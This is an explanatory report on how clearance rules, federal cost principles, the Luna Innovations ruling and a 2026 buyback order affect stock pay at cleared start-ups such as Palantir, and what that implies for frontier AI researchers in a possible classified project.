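# Stock pay at venture-backed companies doing classified work, and what it shows for frontier AI researchers

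## Clearances, start-up stock and AI researchers

Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril are American technology companies that grew with venture capital funding, hold classified contracts with the US government and pay their staff partly in stock. Palantir makes data-analysis software, SpaceX makes rockets and satellites, and Anduril makes drones and other weapons. Their engineers may work on government secrets while owning shares in the company. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, also pay their researchers largely in stock. Since 2024, several writers have proposed moving some AI research at these companies into classified programmes, but it is unclear what would then happen to the researchers' shares.

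No clearance rule forbids stock pay as such. The limits come instead from rules on which costs the government will reimburse, rules on who may own a cleared company, and conflict-of-interest law, which mostly affects people who enter government service while still holding company stock.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

The government checks the company and the person separately. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it applies to the company rather than a building, and the company needs further approval to store classified material on site. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Five agencies administer them, including the Departments of Defense and Energy. The Defense Counterintelligence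 and Security Agency (DCSA) does so for defence contractors.

A start-up cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and can do so only if the work requires classified access. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage, before the start-up has won the contract. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to Ashley Jones in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net. The agency gives no estimate of how long a clearance takes.

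The part of the manual that governs the decision, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, sets nine conditions, none of which concerns how the company pays its people. The company must need the access, exist under US or tribal law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior management official, its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme must all hold personnel clearances. It must keep enough cleared staff to run the system. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that the agency judges inconsistent with the national interest. Two catch-all conditions require it to pose no unacceptable risk and to meet any other access rules that apply to it.

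A company's key management personnel are the directors and officers who must either hold clearances or be formally excluded from classified matters. Exclusion is useful to venture-backed companies because their boards usually include investors. If the agency agrees that a director does not need access, the company can exclude that director from classified information and keep them on the board. The security officer and the insider-threat official cannot be excluded, so they must hold clearances.

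*Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, from the law blog SmallGovCon, quotes a definition of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). In substance, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. Stock matters because owning shares can give a foreign interest that power, as can contracts and influence over board elections.

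The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328* goes through each of the current version's nine questions. The first covers any foreign holding of 5 percent or more of any class of stock, and holdings by several people from one country count together. Another covers any foreign power over the choice of directors, including an unused veto. Others cover foreign debt, contracts and revenue, with a threshold of 5 percent of revenue from one foreign customer or 15 percent from all of them. An ordinary employee's grant, at a few hundredths of a percent, is far below the 5 percent ownership threshold, but a foreign investment fund's stake might well reach it.

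A "yes" on the form triggers a review but does not by itself disqualify the company. DCSA weighs eight factors to decide what protection is enough. If the foreign holder cannot elect a director, the board only has to pass a resolution certifying that it can keep that holder away from classified information. If a foreign interest has a seat on the board, the company needs a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director. If a foreign interest effectively controls the company, a special security agreement lets it keep a minority voice, but the company may then need a further government finding before it can see the most sensitive categories of material. The strictest option, a voting trust or proxy agreement, gives the foreign owner's votes to cleared US citizens. SpaceX is the best-documented case of how foreign shareholders fare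 in practice.

If a company refuses to negotiate protections, the agency invalidates its clearance, which cuts it off from new classified contracts. If no protection can remove the risk, the agency revokes the clearance. Employees who hold stock share the financial loss, though they had no say in who invested. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending the review to most unclassified defence contracts above $5 million. The law firm Pillsbury reports that, by the Pentagon's count, this could affect 37,740 entities.

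### How an employee gets a personnel clearance

A personnel clearance is the government's finding that an individual may have access to classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. The employer nominates the employee, and may do so while still bidding for the work, so that the company and the employee are checked at the same time. Nobody sees anything classified until both are cleared. Even then, the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information.

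The investigation covers much more than a commercial background check. It examines financial stability, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, employment history and social media, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere. Applicants fill in long government forms and give fingerprints, and some take a polygraph test. Scrutiny continues after clearance through automated checks of records, and the 2020 rule that issued the operating manual requires cleared staff to report foreign travel and contacts.

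The financial questions are meant to find people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail. A large holding of stock doesn't count against anyone by that standard, but debt might, and an employee who had borrowed heavily to buy shares would probably have to explain the loan.

For many AI researchers, citizenship is a bigger obstacle than stock. Ordinarily, only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance; a non-citizen needs a limited access authorisation, which is a narrow exception. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a senior researcher at a leading US lab as saying that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad. This is one insider's estimate, and many foreign-born researchers are now citizens, but it suggests that a classified project would lose some candidates over citizenship before their shares became an issue.

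### One stock grant, from hiring to sale

Start-ups pay in stock because they are short of cash and want staff to care what the company is worth. Suppose an engineer, Dana, joins a start-up that has 100 million shares. On top of her salary, she receives stock options, which give her the right to buy 40,000 shares later at $5 each, a price fixed when the company grants the options.

Dana has to earn the option, which vests over four years, a quarter of it after the first year and the rest month by month. If she leaves after eleven months, she keeps none of it. If she leaves after two years, perhaps for a government job, she keeps the right to buy 20,000 shares but loses it for the other 20,000. She may then have only a few months to find the $100,000 she needs to buy her vested shares.

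Dana stays, and in her second year the company sells 25 million new shares to investors at $20. There are now 125 million shares, so her 40,000 fall from 0.04 percent of the company to 0.032 percent, which is called dilution. She is still better off, because she can pay $5 for a share similar to those investors just bought for $20, although investors' shares usually carry extra rights. Shares that the company issues to its own staff dilute everyone in the same way, which is how existing shareholders bear the cost of stock pay.

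So far her gain exists only on paper, because the company's shares don't trade on an exchange and its rules generally stop staff from selling to whomever they like. At the end of her third year the company arranges a tender offer, in which approved investors buy employees' shares at a set price. The price is $30, and each employee may sell up to a fifth of what has vested. Dana has 30,000 vested options. She exercises 6,000 of them at a cost of $30,000, sells the shares for $180,000 and clears $150,000 before tax. The buyers' identities matter at a cleared company, because it will have to report a foreign fund on Form 328 if the fund buys enough stock over successive tender offers.

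Two years later the company lists on the stock market at $40 a share. Dana's remaining 34,000 options have all vested and show a gain of $1.19 million, but a lock-up prevents insiders from selling for six months. When the lock-up ends, the price is $32. She exercises the options for $170,000, sells the shares for $1,088,000 and has $918,000 left before tax.

Many companies, particularly large ones, grant restricted stock units (RSUs) instead. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once conditions are met, so Dana would not have had to buy anything. An RSU would also have kept some value if the share price had dropped below $5, when her option would be worthless. Private companies often require a stock market listing or a sale of the company, as well as years of service, before delivering the shares. They do this because tax falls due when the shares arrive, and an employee cannot easily pay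 it with shares that nobody is allowed to buy.

Taxpayers may also bear some of the cost of Dana's grant, depending on the company's contracts. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee. A separate cost rule determines how much of the cost of employee stock the government will repay. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed price whatever the work costs the company. The company can use that money to reward its engineers however it likes, but it must cover any overrun itself.

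### Proposals for a classified AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put forward the best-known version of the idea of a classified AI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work. He presented this more as a prediction than a wish. His main argument was that no start-up could stop a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its models, so the state would have to step in.

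He expected the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise them outright. This might take the form of a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, with the AI companies merging more or less voluntarily. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The chapter mentions pay only in a joke that the site would lack the comforts of the "ridiculously-overcomped-AI-researcher-lifestyle".

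What happens to researchers' shares depends largely on details he skipped. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are publicly traded, and their engineers with clearances can own the stock. If AI companies became contractors like these, researchers could keep their shares. A merger would be much more complicated, because somebody would have to set an exchange rate between OpenAI's shares and Anthropic's and decide whether unvested awards would remain valid.

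Within months, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes that recommendation and describes one legal route to such a program. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The government might use the Act to take over the computing power that other projects need, which would centralise the work without formally nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether this is feasible.

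Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that the government could not fund such a project alone and that it would have to be a public-private partnership. They proposed that if the project developed a model it could sell safely, the profits would go back to the original investors, possibly in proportion to each company's market value at the time of a merger. The funding plan does not deal with staff. A researcher who already owned shares might receive some of the profits, but one whose stock had not yet vested might not.

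Harris and Harris describe a project far from any city, whose staff would hand over phones and laptops for inspection and live under surveillance. They suspect that many of the best researchers would put up with this because they see the work as a calling and would hate to be left behind. That may be true of some of them, but it is a guess, because these researchers currently have both the calling and the shares and have not yet been asked to choose between them.

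Two later plans also keep a role for private money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dismisses a fully state-run project as very unlikely because of cost, law and state capacity, and favours a US-led partnership with allied countries. It argues that companies would take part willingly if they could profit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an international body that would contract the development out to one or more AI companies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founding countries 15 percent, and countries that agree not to train rival models 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be sold to others, including companies and private individuals. The people who would build the system get no allotment, though they could presumably buy shares or keep holding stock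 in the contractor. The Forethought note does recognise a recruitment problem, since it lists as one advantage of an international project that top American researchers might be more willing to join it than a purely national one.

Discussion of the subject has since spread beyond specialists. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces this to early 2026, when the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

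That August, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors lost faith in them. Under the plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), employees would give up their equity, and their salaries would be "aligned to the civil service". Anyone who objected could leave for whatever private companies still paid more. The plan is for open public laboratories, not classified ones, and it applies only after a crash in which the shares would have lost most of their value anyway. Employees would find the same offer far harder to accept while their shares were still very valuable.

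Gekker and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that the government help AI companies obtain facility clearances. The government would also either extend personnel clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or run tailored background investigations that stop short of a formal clearance. Without such vetting, they point out, an AI company cannot bid on classified contracts or see classified intelligence about spies targeting its models. Of the proposals, this is by far the closest to what Palantir, SpaceX and Anduril already do. Researchers would keep the same employer and so, presumably, the same stock. Gekker and colleagues do not mention pay in their chapter on vetting, but they warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research and put off the most talented people.

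## Government rules on paying for employee stock

Gekker and colleagues' proposal would presumably let AI researchers do classified work while keeping their employer and their shares, but somebody would still have to pay for the shares. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the government may repay what the stock was worth when the company awarded it, but not any later rise in the price. Existing shareholders bear the cost of that rise, and outside buyers supply the cash when employees sell.

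A newer restriction affects private companies that buy back shares from their employees to give them cash. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop underperforming defence contractors from buying back their own stock.

### What the cost rules allow

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for federal purchasing. Part 31 sets out which of a contractor's costs are allowable, and the government repays only those. Its section on pay, 31.205-6, *Compensation for personal services*, permits pay in cash, stock or other assets, but it treats an award of shares very differently from an award that depends on the share price rising.

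Under paragraph (i), any pay "calculated, or valued, based on changes in the price of corporate securities" is unallowable. The paragraph's heading lists stock options and stock appreciation rights as examples. Stock appreciation rights pay an employee the rise in the share price without requiring the employee to buy shares. Pay in the form of dividends is also unallowable, as is cash paid to an employee for giving up options.

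Paragraph (d)(2) covers pay in actual shares. The company values the shares at their fair market value on the first date it knows how many the employee will get. If it charges the cost before handing over the shares, it must allow for employees who leave and forfeit them. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks contractors' bills for the Pentagon. Its guidebook chapter for auditors, *Bonuses and Incentive Compensation*, says that paragraph (i) does not exclude payments in actual stock and that contractors don't commonly pay people this way.

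An RSU for a fixed number of shares probably falls under paragraph (d)(2), because it has a value on the award date even if the price never moves, but neither the regulation nor the DCAA chapter mentions RSUs. Since the employee receives the shares later, the rules on deferred pay would also apply. Under those rules, a company cannot bill for an award for work done in an earlier period.

AI companies that merged into a national project, as Aschenbrenner expected, would face a further limit on retention pay. Buyers of technology companies often offer staff extra pay to stay after the deal. Paragraph (l) makes such payments unallowable if the company introduced the plan because of a change in ownership or control. The merged company could still offer them to its researchers, but its shareholders would have to cover the cost.

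### Luna's stock options

Luna Innovations, a fibre-optics company in Roanoke, Virginia, tried to charge the government for stock options and lost. It went public in June 2006 and did much of its government work for the Pentagon on a cost-reimbursement basis. In 2007 it gave selected employees and officers options that generally lasted ten years, with an exercise price equal to the market price on the day of the grant.

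Accounting rules for listed companies required Luna to estimate the options' value at grant and record it as an expense. Luna put $2,291,790 of this expense into its pool of general and administrative costs, which a company spreads over all its contracts. In June 2015 a contracting officer removed the whole amount from the pool and demanded $1,141,421, made up of a penalty of $834,441, interest of $211,647 and $95,333 for overbilling. The penalty equaled the part of the option cost that belonged to contracts with a penalty clause.

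Luna took the dispute to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between the Pentagon and its contractors. In *Luna Innovations, Inc.* (November 2017), Judge D'Alessandris ruled on the board's behalf that the cost was unallowable but that Luna should not have to pay the penalty.

The first part of the ruling depended on how Luna had valued the options. An option to buy at today's market price brings no gain to an employee who exercises it today. Its value comes from the possibility that the price will rise. Luna estimated that value with the Black-Scholes formula, named after the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, who published it in 1973. For a share that pays no dividend, the formula is:

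C = S × N(d₁) − X × e^(−rt) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/X) + (r + σ²/2) × t] / (σ√t)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√t

Here C is the value of the option, S is the current share price, X is the exercise price, t is the number of years until exercise and r is the interest rate on a safe investment. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the share price swings over a year. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below d.

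Luna's stock had not traded long enough to give a reliable volatility, so the company used the average for eight similar companies, 63 percent. It set t at 7.5 years, halfway between full vesting at five years and expiry at ten. If the share price and the exercise price are both $10 and the interest rate is 4.7 percent, the formula values the option at about $6.78. With volatility almost at zero, the value drops to $2.97, or 44 percent of the first figure. Luna ran the same test on its actual grants and got 43 to 44 percent.

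That test hurt Luna's case. The company had argued that pay is "based on" price changes only if they are its main component, and that volatility was just one of five inputs. D'Alessandris replied that volatility was one of the most important inputs, if not the most important. He said Luna would lose even under its own definition, because the options lost more than half their value without volatility.

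Luna also pointed out that it had used other companies' volatility. The board had rejected a similar argument from the defence contractor Raytheon because paragraph (i) covers corporate securities in general, not only the contractor's own. Finally, Luna argued that it had fixed the value at grant, so later price changes could not affect the charge. D'Alessandris accepted that this was true but found it irrelevant under the rule's wording. He explained that the rule reflects a concern that pay based on share prices does not represent work the employee performed.

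### Why Luna escaped the penalty

An "expressly unallowable" cost is one that a law, regulation or contract specifically names as unallowable. The government doesn't reimburse any unallowable cost, but if a company bills for an expressly unallowable one, it may also owe a penalty equal to the amount it should not have billed. To justify the penalty, the government had to show that no one in Luna's position could reasonably have thought the cost allowable.

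D'Alessandris found that reasonable people could have disagreed. The board had never ruled on the Black-Scholes formula. Luna had hired a retired DCAA auditor to review its submissions. DCAA's staff all thought the cost was unallowable but disagreed about why, and one specialist had warned by email that paragraph (i) was the wrong basis for challenging it.

He also distinguished the case from earlier ones involving the defence contractors Raytheon and Exelis. Those companies had decided how much to pay after seeing how their shares performed against competitors'. Luna had decided in advance how many options to award and used the formula only to value them for its accounts. The ruling removed the basis for the $834,441 penalty and the interest on it, and the board left the two sides to settle the remaining sums.

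A company that did what Luna did would probably find it harder today to argue that it had made an honest mistake. D'Alessandris warned that mathematical complexity alone might not protect the next contractor, and DCAA's guidebook calls stock options "expressly unallowable" without mentioning Luna's partial victory.

The ruling matters to start-ups because they usually grant options like Luna's, with an exercise price equal to the current value of a share. Two DCAA employees acknowledged that an option with a lower exercise price might be partly allowable, since it has some value on the first day. But US tax law penalises employees who receive discounted options, so companies rarely grant them.

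### The rewritten FAR and the cap on pay

The Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025, but Part 31 has changed little. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the new version for its own purchases that July. The edits cut more than 1,300 words, but most of the content remained because it implements appropriations law, according to the SEC's *Class Deviation for Federal Acquisition Regulation Part 31* (2025). The Pentagon was due to adopt the rewritten FAR on 1 February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. Formal rulemaking began in June, and the White House promised two more packages of proposed rules in *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026).

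*Contract Cost Principles and Procedures*, a marked-up copy from the law firm Schwabe, shows the old and new wording. The rule on price changes moves from paragraph (i) to (h), and the rule on valuing shares moves from (d)(2) to (c)(2). Both keep their substance, but one small edit could affect penalties. The old text mentions stock options only in a heading. The new text makes that heading part of a sentence under which pay of this kind "is unallowable as follows". The test for a penalty is whether the rule names options and states that they are unallowable, and the new wording comes closer to meeting it.

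The government also caps how much of an employee's annual pay it will reimburse, though the company may pay more. On contracts awarded since 24 June 2014, the cap applies to every employee. Salary, bonuses and deferred pay count towards it, as do otherwise allowable stock awards, according to DCAA's guidebook.

DCAA told its auditors to use a cap of $671,000 for 2025. The consultants Shire and Buchanan (2026) calculated a cap of $695,000 for 2026 in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*. They raised the 2025 cap in line with a federal index of employment costs, which is the method the law prescribes, but their figure is not official. Even below the cap, the government reimburses pay only if it is reasonable for the work, which a contracting officer may judge by comparing it with pay at companies of similar size or in the same industry. High pay across the AI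 industry could therefore help a company justify high salaries, but only up to the cap.

The head of an agency may make narrow exceptions to the cap for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to skills it needs. AI researchers seem to be strong candidates. The agency must consider each person's duties and how much of the pay would come from taxpayers. The budget director must report any exceptions to Congress, according to a White House (2024) notice on the cap. An exception would lift the cap on a researcher's allowable pay but would not make gains on stock allowable.

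### Who pays for one researcher's stock

Suppose a researcher, Maya, earns a salary of $300,000 and receives 10,000 shares when the price is $30, so her stock is worth $300,000 at grant. She earns all of the stock over one year, during which she works only on one government contract. Her company has 100 million shares. The price later rises to $300, and she sells her stock for $3 million.

| Part of Maya's pay | Cost-reimbursement contract | Fixed-price contract |
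|---|---|---|
| $300,000 salary | The government repays the company | The company pays it out of the agreed price |
| $300,000 of stock, valued at grant | The government repays the company if her total pay is reasonable | Shareholders bear it through dilution, though the agreed price may cover it |
| $2.7 million rise in value | Shareholders bear it through dilution | Shareholders bear it through dilution |
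| $3 million in cash when she sells | Outside buyers pay her | Outside buyers pay her |

Under the cost-reimbursement contract, the company can bill $600,000 for her year's work, which is below the cap. It spent no cash on the shares, so the $300,000 it receives for them compensates the other shareholders for dilution at the grant price. When the share price rises to $300, the bill stays the same because the FAR values the shares at grant.

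The other shareholders bear the remaining $2.7 million. If the company had kept those 10,000 shares and sold them to investors at $300, it would have raised $3 million for all its shareholders. Instead it received Maya's work and $300,000 from the government. Each existing holder's stake is about 0.01 percent smaller than it would have been. Few are likely to mind, since their own shares have also risen tenfold.

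The buyer pays Maya $3 million and gets shares worth that much at the current price. Neither the company nor the government pays anything at this stage. Taxpayers may still contribute indirectly, because if investors bid up the shares in expectation of large profits from government contracts, some of Maya's gain reflects money the government has yet to spend.

Under the fixed-price contract, the government might agree to pay $1 million for a finished piece of software. The company doesn't have to justify Maya's stock to an auditor afterwards. This suits a company like SpaceX, which gets much of its government revenue from fixed-price contracts.

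The cost rules can still affect a fixed price while it is being negotiated. Part 31 applies whenever officials analyse a company's costs to negotiate a price, so the estimate could include Maya's $600,000 but not a forecast of her gains. Officials need not look at her stock at all if they accept a market price for a commercial product, a kind of purchase that Palantir sued to make the Army consider. More companies may soon have fixed-price contracts. According to PRIA, a service that summarises federal rules, an executive order of 30 April 2026 made these contracts the default, and some other contracts now need written approval from the head of the agency.

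If Maya had instead received options at the market price, the company could bill only her salary under a cost-reimbursement contract, because Luna's method of valuing options makes their cost unallowable.

A much larger grant would also change the result. Suppose her shares were worth $3 million on the day she received them. With a cap of $695,000, the company could bill her $300,000 salary and at most $395,000 of the stock. Shareholders would bear the other $2.605 million even if the share price never rose. If the stock vested evenly over four years, and her salary and the cap stayed the same, the company could bill $395,000 of it each year, or $1.58 million in total, and shareholders would bear the other $1.42 million. For highly paid AI researchers, the cap could therefore matter as much as the rule on price rises.

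### Executive Order 14372

President Trump signed *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Executive Order 14372) on 7 January 2026. Unlike the cost rules, it restricts what a company does with its own profits. The order says the United States makes excellent weapons, but too few of them and too slowly. It also says many large contractors have fallen behind on existing contracts while spending money on buybacks and "excessive dividends" that could have gone into production.

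Under the opening section, underperforming contractors may not pay dividends or buy back stock, "effective immediately". The enforcement sections are much narrower. They directed the Secretary of War to identify, within 30 days and continually after that, contractors for "critical weapons, supplies, and equipment" that met two conditions. The contractor had to be performing badly, investing too little of its own capital, giving government work too little priority or producing too slowly. It also had to have bought back stock or made a corporate distribution, such as a dividend, during the same period.

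A contractor on the list gets notice of the problem and may submit a remedial plan, approved by its board, within 15 days. If the plan doesn't satisfy the secretary, he may use any remedies that existing contracts and laws provide, including the Defense Production Act. He must first consider the contractor's financial condition. The government may also stop helping the company win sales abroad. Trump separately asked the SEC's chairman to consider withdrawing Rule 10b-18, a legal protection for buybacks, from contractors on the list.

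A broader provision covers future contracts. Trump gave the secretary 60 days, until 8 March, to take steps to put new terms into every future contract and renewal with "any new or existing defense contractor". The terms would ban buybacks and distributions during a period of poor performance. They would also require companies to tie executives' incentive pay to on-time delivery and higher production, and forbid tying it to short-term financial measures such as free cash flow, or earnings per share driven by buybacks. If a contractor performed badly, the secretary could freeze its executives' base salaries, except for inflation increases, while he reviewed their incentive pay.

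These limits on pay apply to executives, so they would not cover an ordinary researcher's RSUs. If an executive's RSUs vest with years of service, they don't depend on cash flow or earnings per share, but the secretary could still object that they fail to reward delivery.

It is unclear how far the Pentagon has put these terms into contracts. Congress has taken up the idea separately, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a restriction on contractors' buybacks as part of the annual defence policy bill (Jamison, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*).

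Pillsbury, a law firm that advises contractors, called the secretary's discretion to decide which contractors are underperforming broad, and lawyers writing in Law360 noted that contractors have little time to fix problems. The order does not define "defense contractor", "buy-back" or "corporate distribution", so a company cannot be sure in advance what it may do.

Contractors can also object on economic grounds. Investors finance factories in the hope of making a profit, and a government that blocks payouts may make it more expensive to raise capital for the next factory. Some delays also begin with late budgets or changed requirements at the Pentagon. The government's best answer is that the limits apply only during poor performance, but that answer depends on the secretary measuring performance fairly.

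### Would a company's own tender offer count?

If outside investors buy employees' shares in a tender offer, the company is neither buying back its stock nor paying cash to shareholders, so the order gives no obvious ground for objecting. If the company buys the shares with its own cash, the purchase looks like a buyback in the ordinary sense, and the order makes no exception for purchases from employees. Company law in many states also treats a company's purchase of its own shares as a distribution, so the order might still cover the purchase as a distribution even if it did not count as a buyback.

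The order's contract terms are supposed to ban "any stock buy-back" during poor performance, so a cautious company would probably assume that the ban covers a tender offer paid for with its own money. A company could reasonably argue that the order had a different purpose. Trump complained about money going to investors at the expense of production, whereas letting employees sell shares may help keep the engineers that production depends on. The references to earnings per share and Rule 10b-18 also suggest that the order's drafters had listed companies in mind.

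RSUs raise a similar difficulty. When they turn into shares, many companies keep some of the shares and pay the employee's tax bill in cash. Like a buyback, this uses the company's cash and leaves fewer shares outstanding, though people don't normally call it one. A contractor negotiating the new terms would benefit from asking for separate exceptions for tax withholding and employee tender offers.

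Young companies don't seem to be the main target. The order blames "traditional defense contractors", and K&L Gates' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Limiting Stock Buybacks and Dividends* describes it as aimed at certain large contractors. Start-ups seldom pay dividends and usually spend their cash on growth. The secretary must also consider a contractor's finances, which should help a company that is still losing money.

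The order could still apply to a fast-growing weapons maker. If the company opened its first factory late while spending several hundred million dollars buying shares from its staff, it would be combining slow production with a buyback, which is the conduct the order describes. The company's age would be no defence. It could lower the risk by bringing in outside buyers for the shares, but it would then have to check whether any of them created a foreign ownership problem.

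The order applies less clearly to AI companies, since a language model is not obviously a critical weapon or piece of equipment, though the secretary could argue that it is a critical supply. An AI company might also accept the buyback ban as a term of a new Pentagon contract, whether or not it made anything critical. If it later fell behind on that contract, its researchers would keep their shares but might have to wait for an outside buyer.

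## Palantir before and after its 2020 listing

Palantir's earliest employees waited about 17 years, from its founding in 2003 to its listing in 2020, to sell their shares freely. Until then they relied on private buyers and occasional purchases by the company. Palantir did intelligence work throughout this time, and it largely kept its stock pay outside the government's cost rules by selling finished software at a fixed price. The listing made buyers easy to find. It also let the public own shares in a company whose classified programmes they cannot examine, while some of the employees selling those shares know the programmes well.

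### Options in place of salary

Palantir began by writing software to help US intelligence agencies with counterterrorism. One of its first investors was In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture fund that the CIA set up in 1999 to get early access to commercial technology. In-Q-Tel reportedly invested about $2 million, much less than co-founder Peter Thiel and his venture fund did, but it introduced Palantir's engineers to CIA analysts who could try out the software. The press still associated Palantir with the CIA a decade later, as in the headline *CIA-Backed Palantir Just Bought This Entire Startup Team* (Shen, 2016).

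Palantir capped salaries far below what the best engineers could earn elsewhere in Silicon Valley and made up the difference in stock options, according to BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Seeks To Muzzle Former Employees*. For years few people left. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder, described annual turnover of under 10 percent as "amazingly low", according to Fortune (2016).

This worked as long as the shares kept rising and staff believed they could eventually sell them. By 2016 employees doubted both. Investors had valued Palantir at $20 billion the year before, but growth in the share value had slowed and the company had no evident plan to list. At an internal question session early that year, the question with the most votes (259) was a complaint that cash pay was below the market and total pay was uncompetitive, "even more so due to the illiquidity", according to BuzzFeed News' *Ex-Palantir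 Employees Are Struggling To Sell Their Shares*.

More than 100 people, or 5.8 percent of the staff, left between January and mid-April. In late April, chief executive Alex Karp gave a 20 percent pay rise to everyone who had been there for at least 18 months. Lonsdale said turnover had risen only to the normal level for Silicon Valley, and attributed the pay rise partly to competition for staff and partly to employees' vesting stock. Even by his account, stock alone was no longer enough, and Palantir had to offer more cash.

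### The company buys its own shares

Palantir also offered staff a way to sell their stock. It bought back $50 million of stock in 2015 at $6.13 a share, according to Business Insider's *Secretive $20 billion startup Palantir is buying $225 million of stock*. BuzzFeed News' *Palantir To Buy Up To $225 Million Of Stock From Employees* reported that in 2016 it offered to buy up to $225 million more at $7.40 a share, which was above the value some large investors put on their own shares.

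Each employee could sell 12.5 percent of their equity or $500,000 worth, whichever was lower. The $500,000 limit affected only people with more than $4 million in stock. Somebody with $400,000 in stock could sell $50,000 of it and had to keep the other $350,000.

Former employees faced additional conditions. BuzzFeed News obtained the confidential contract, which the company offered only to "certain" former staff. To sell, they had to:

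- renew their non-disclosure agreements and keep the new contract itself secret;
- promise not to recruit Palantir employees for 12 months;
- give up any legal claims against the company and its executives, including claims they did not yet know about;
- tell Palantir immediately if a reporter contacted them, and send it a copy of the inquiry within three business days.

These promises had little to do with protecting government secrets, since anyone with a clearance had already signed a separate nondisclosure agreement with the government that applies whether or not they own shares. Palantir could ask for the promises because its former staff had few other ways to sell their stock. They could try outside brokers, but the company said it might introduce policies to discourage such sales. A listed company has much less leverage because former employees can sell their shares through an ordinary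 brokerage account.

The wait continued for four more years, and the stock sometimes lost value. Fortune (2019) reported that Palantir had cut the exercise price of employees' options to about $6, in some cases by more than $1. The old options gave employees less reason to stay because their exercise price was higher than the value of a share. The new price implied a company value of about $11 billion, just over half the valuation at which investors had bought shares in 2015.

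### The direct listing

Palantir listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 September 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing holders sell their shares straight to the public and the company sells no new ones. Most direct listings have no lock-up, but Palantir let holders sell only about a fifth of their shares until after it published its annual results in February 2021.

The exchange set a reference price of $7.25, slightly less than Palantir had paid its staff per share in 2016, and the shares opened at $10. Shortly before the listing, in August 2020, the board granted certain officers options on 162 million shares and 3.9 million RSUs, according to Palantir's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*).

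The figures in that report imply a share price of about $178 at the end of 2025. An employee who sold the maximum $500,000 of stock in 2016 gave up about 67,600 shares, which would have been worth $12 million at the end of 2025. Nobody could have known that in 2016, and selling may still have been sensible for someone who needed the money. But the difference shows how much of the reward went to people who could afford to wait.

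### Selling software as a commercial product

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government would not reimburse stock options like Palantir's. Palantir avoids this by selling existing software. It tells investors that it sells only commercial products and services and does not contract to develop custom software for the government.

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA), which requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. A commercial product is, roughly, a type of product that private customers also buy, and it can still qualify if the government needs minor changes to it.

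Palantir tested the law in a dispute with the US Army. In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop a new version of the Distributed Common Ground System, which combines intelligence from many sources for soldiers in the field. Palantir believed its Gotham software could already do the main job. It complained to the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, and lost in May 2016. It then sued in the Court of Federal Claims through a subsidiary, Palantir USG.

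In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (October 2016), Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled that the Army had broken the 1994 law by not properly examining whether a commercial product, modified if necessary, could meet its needs. She barred the Army from awarding the development contract until it had done so, but did not order it to buy anything from Palantir. A federal appeals court upheld her ruling in 2018, and in March 2019 the Army chose Palantir over Raytheon to supply the first part of the system.

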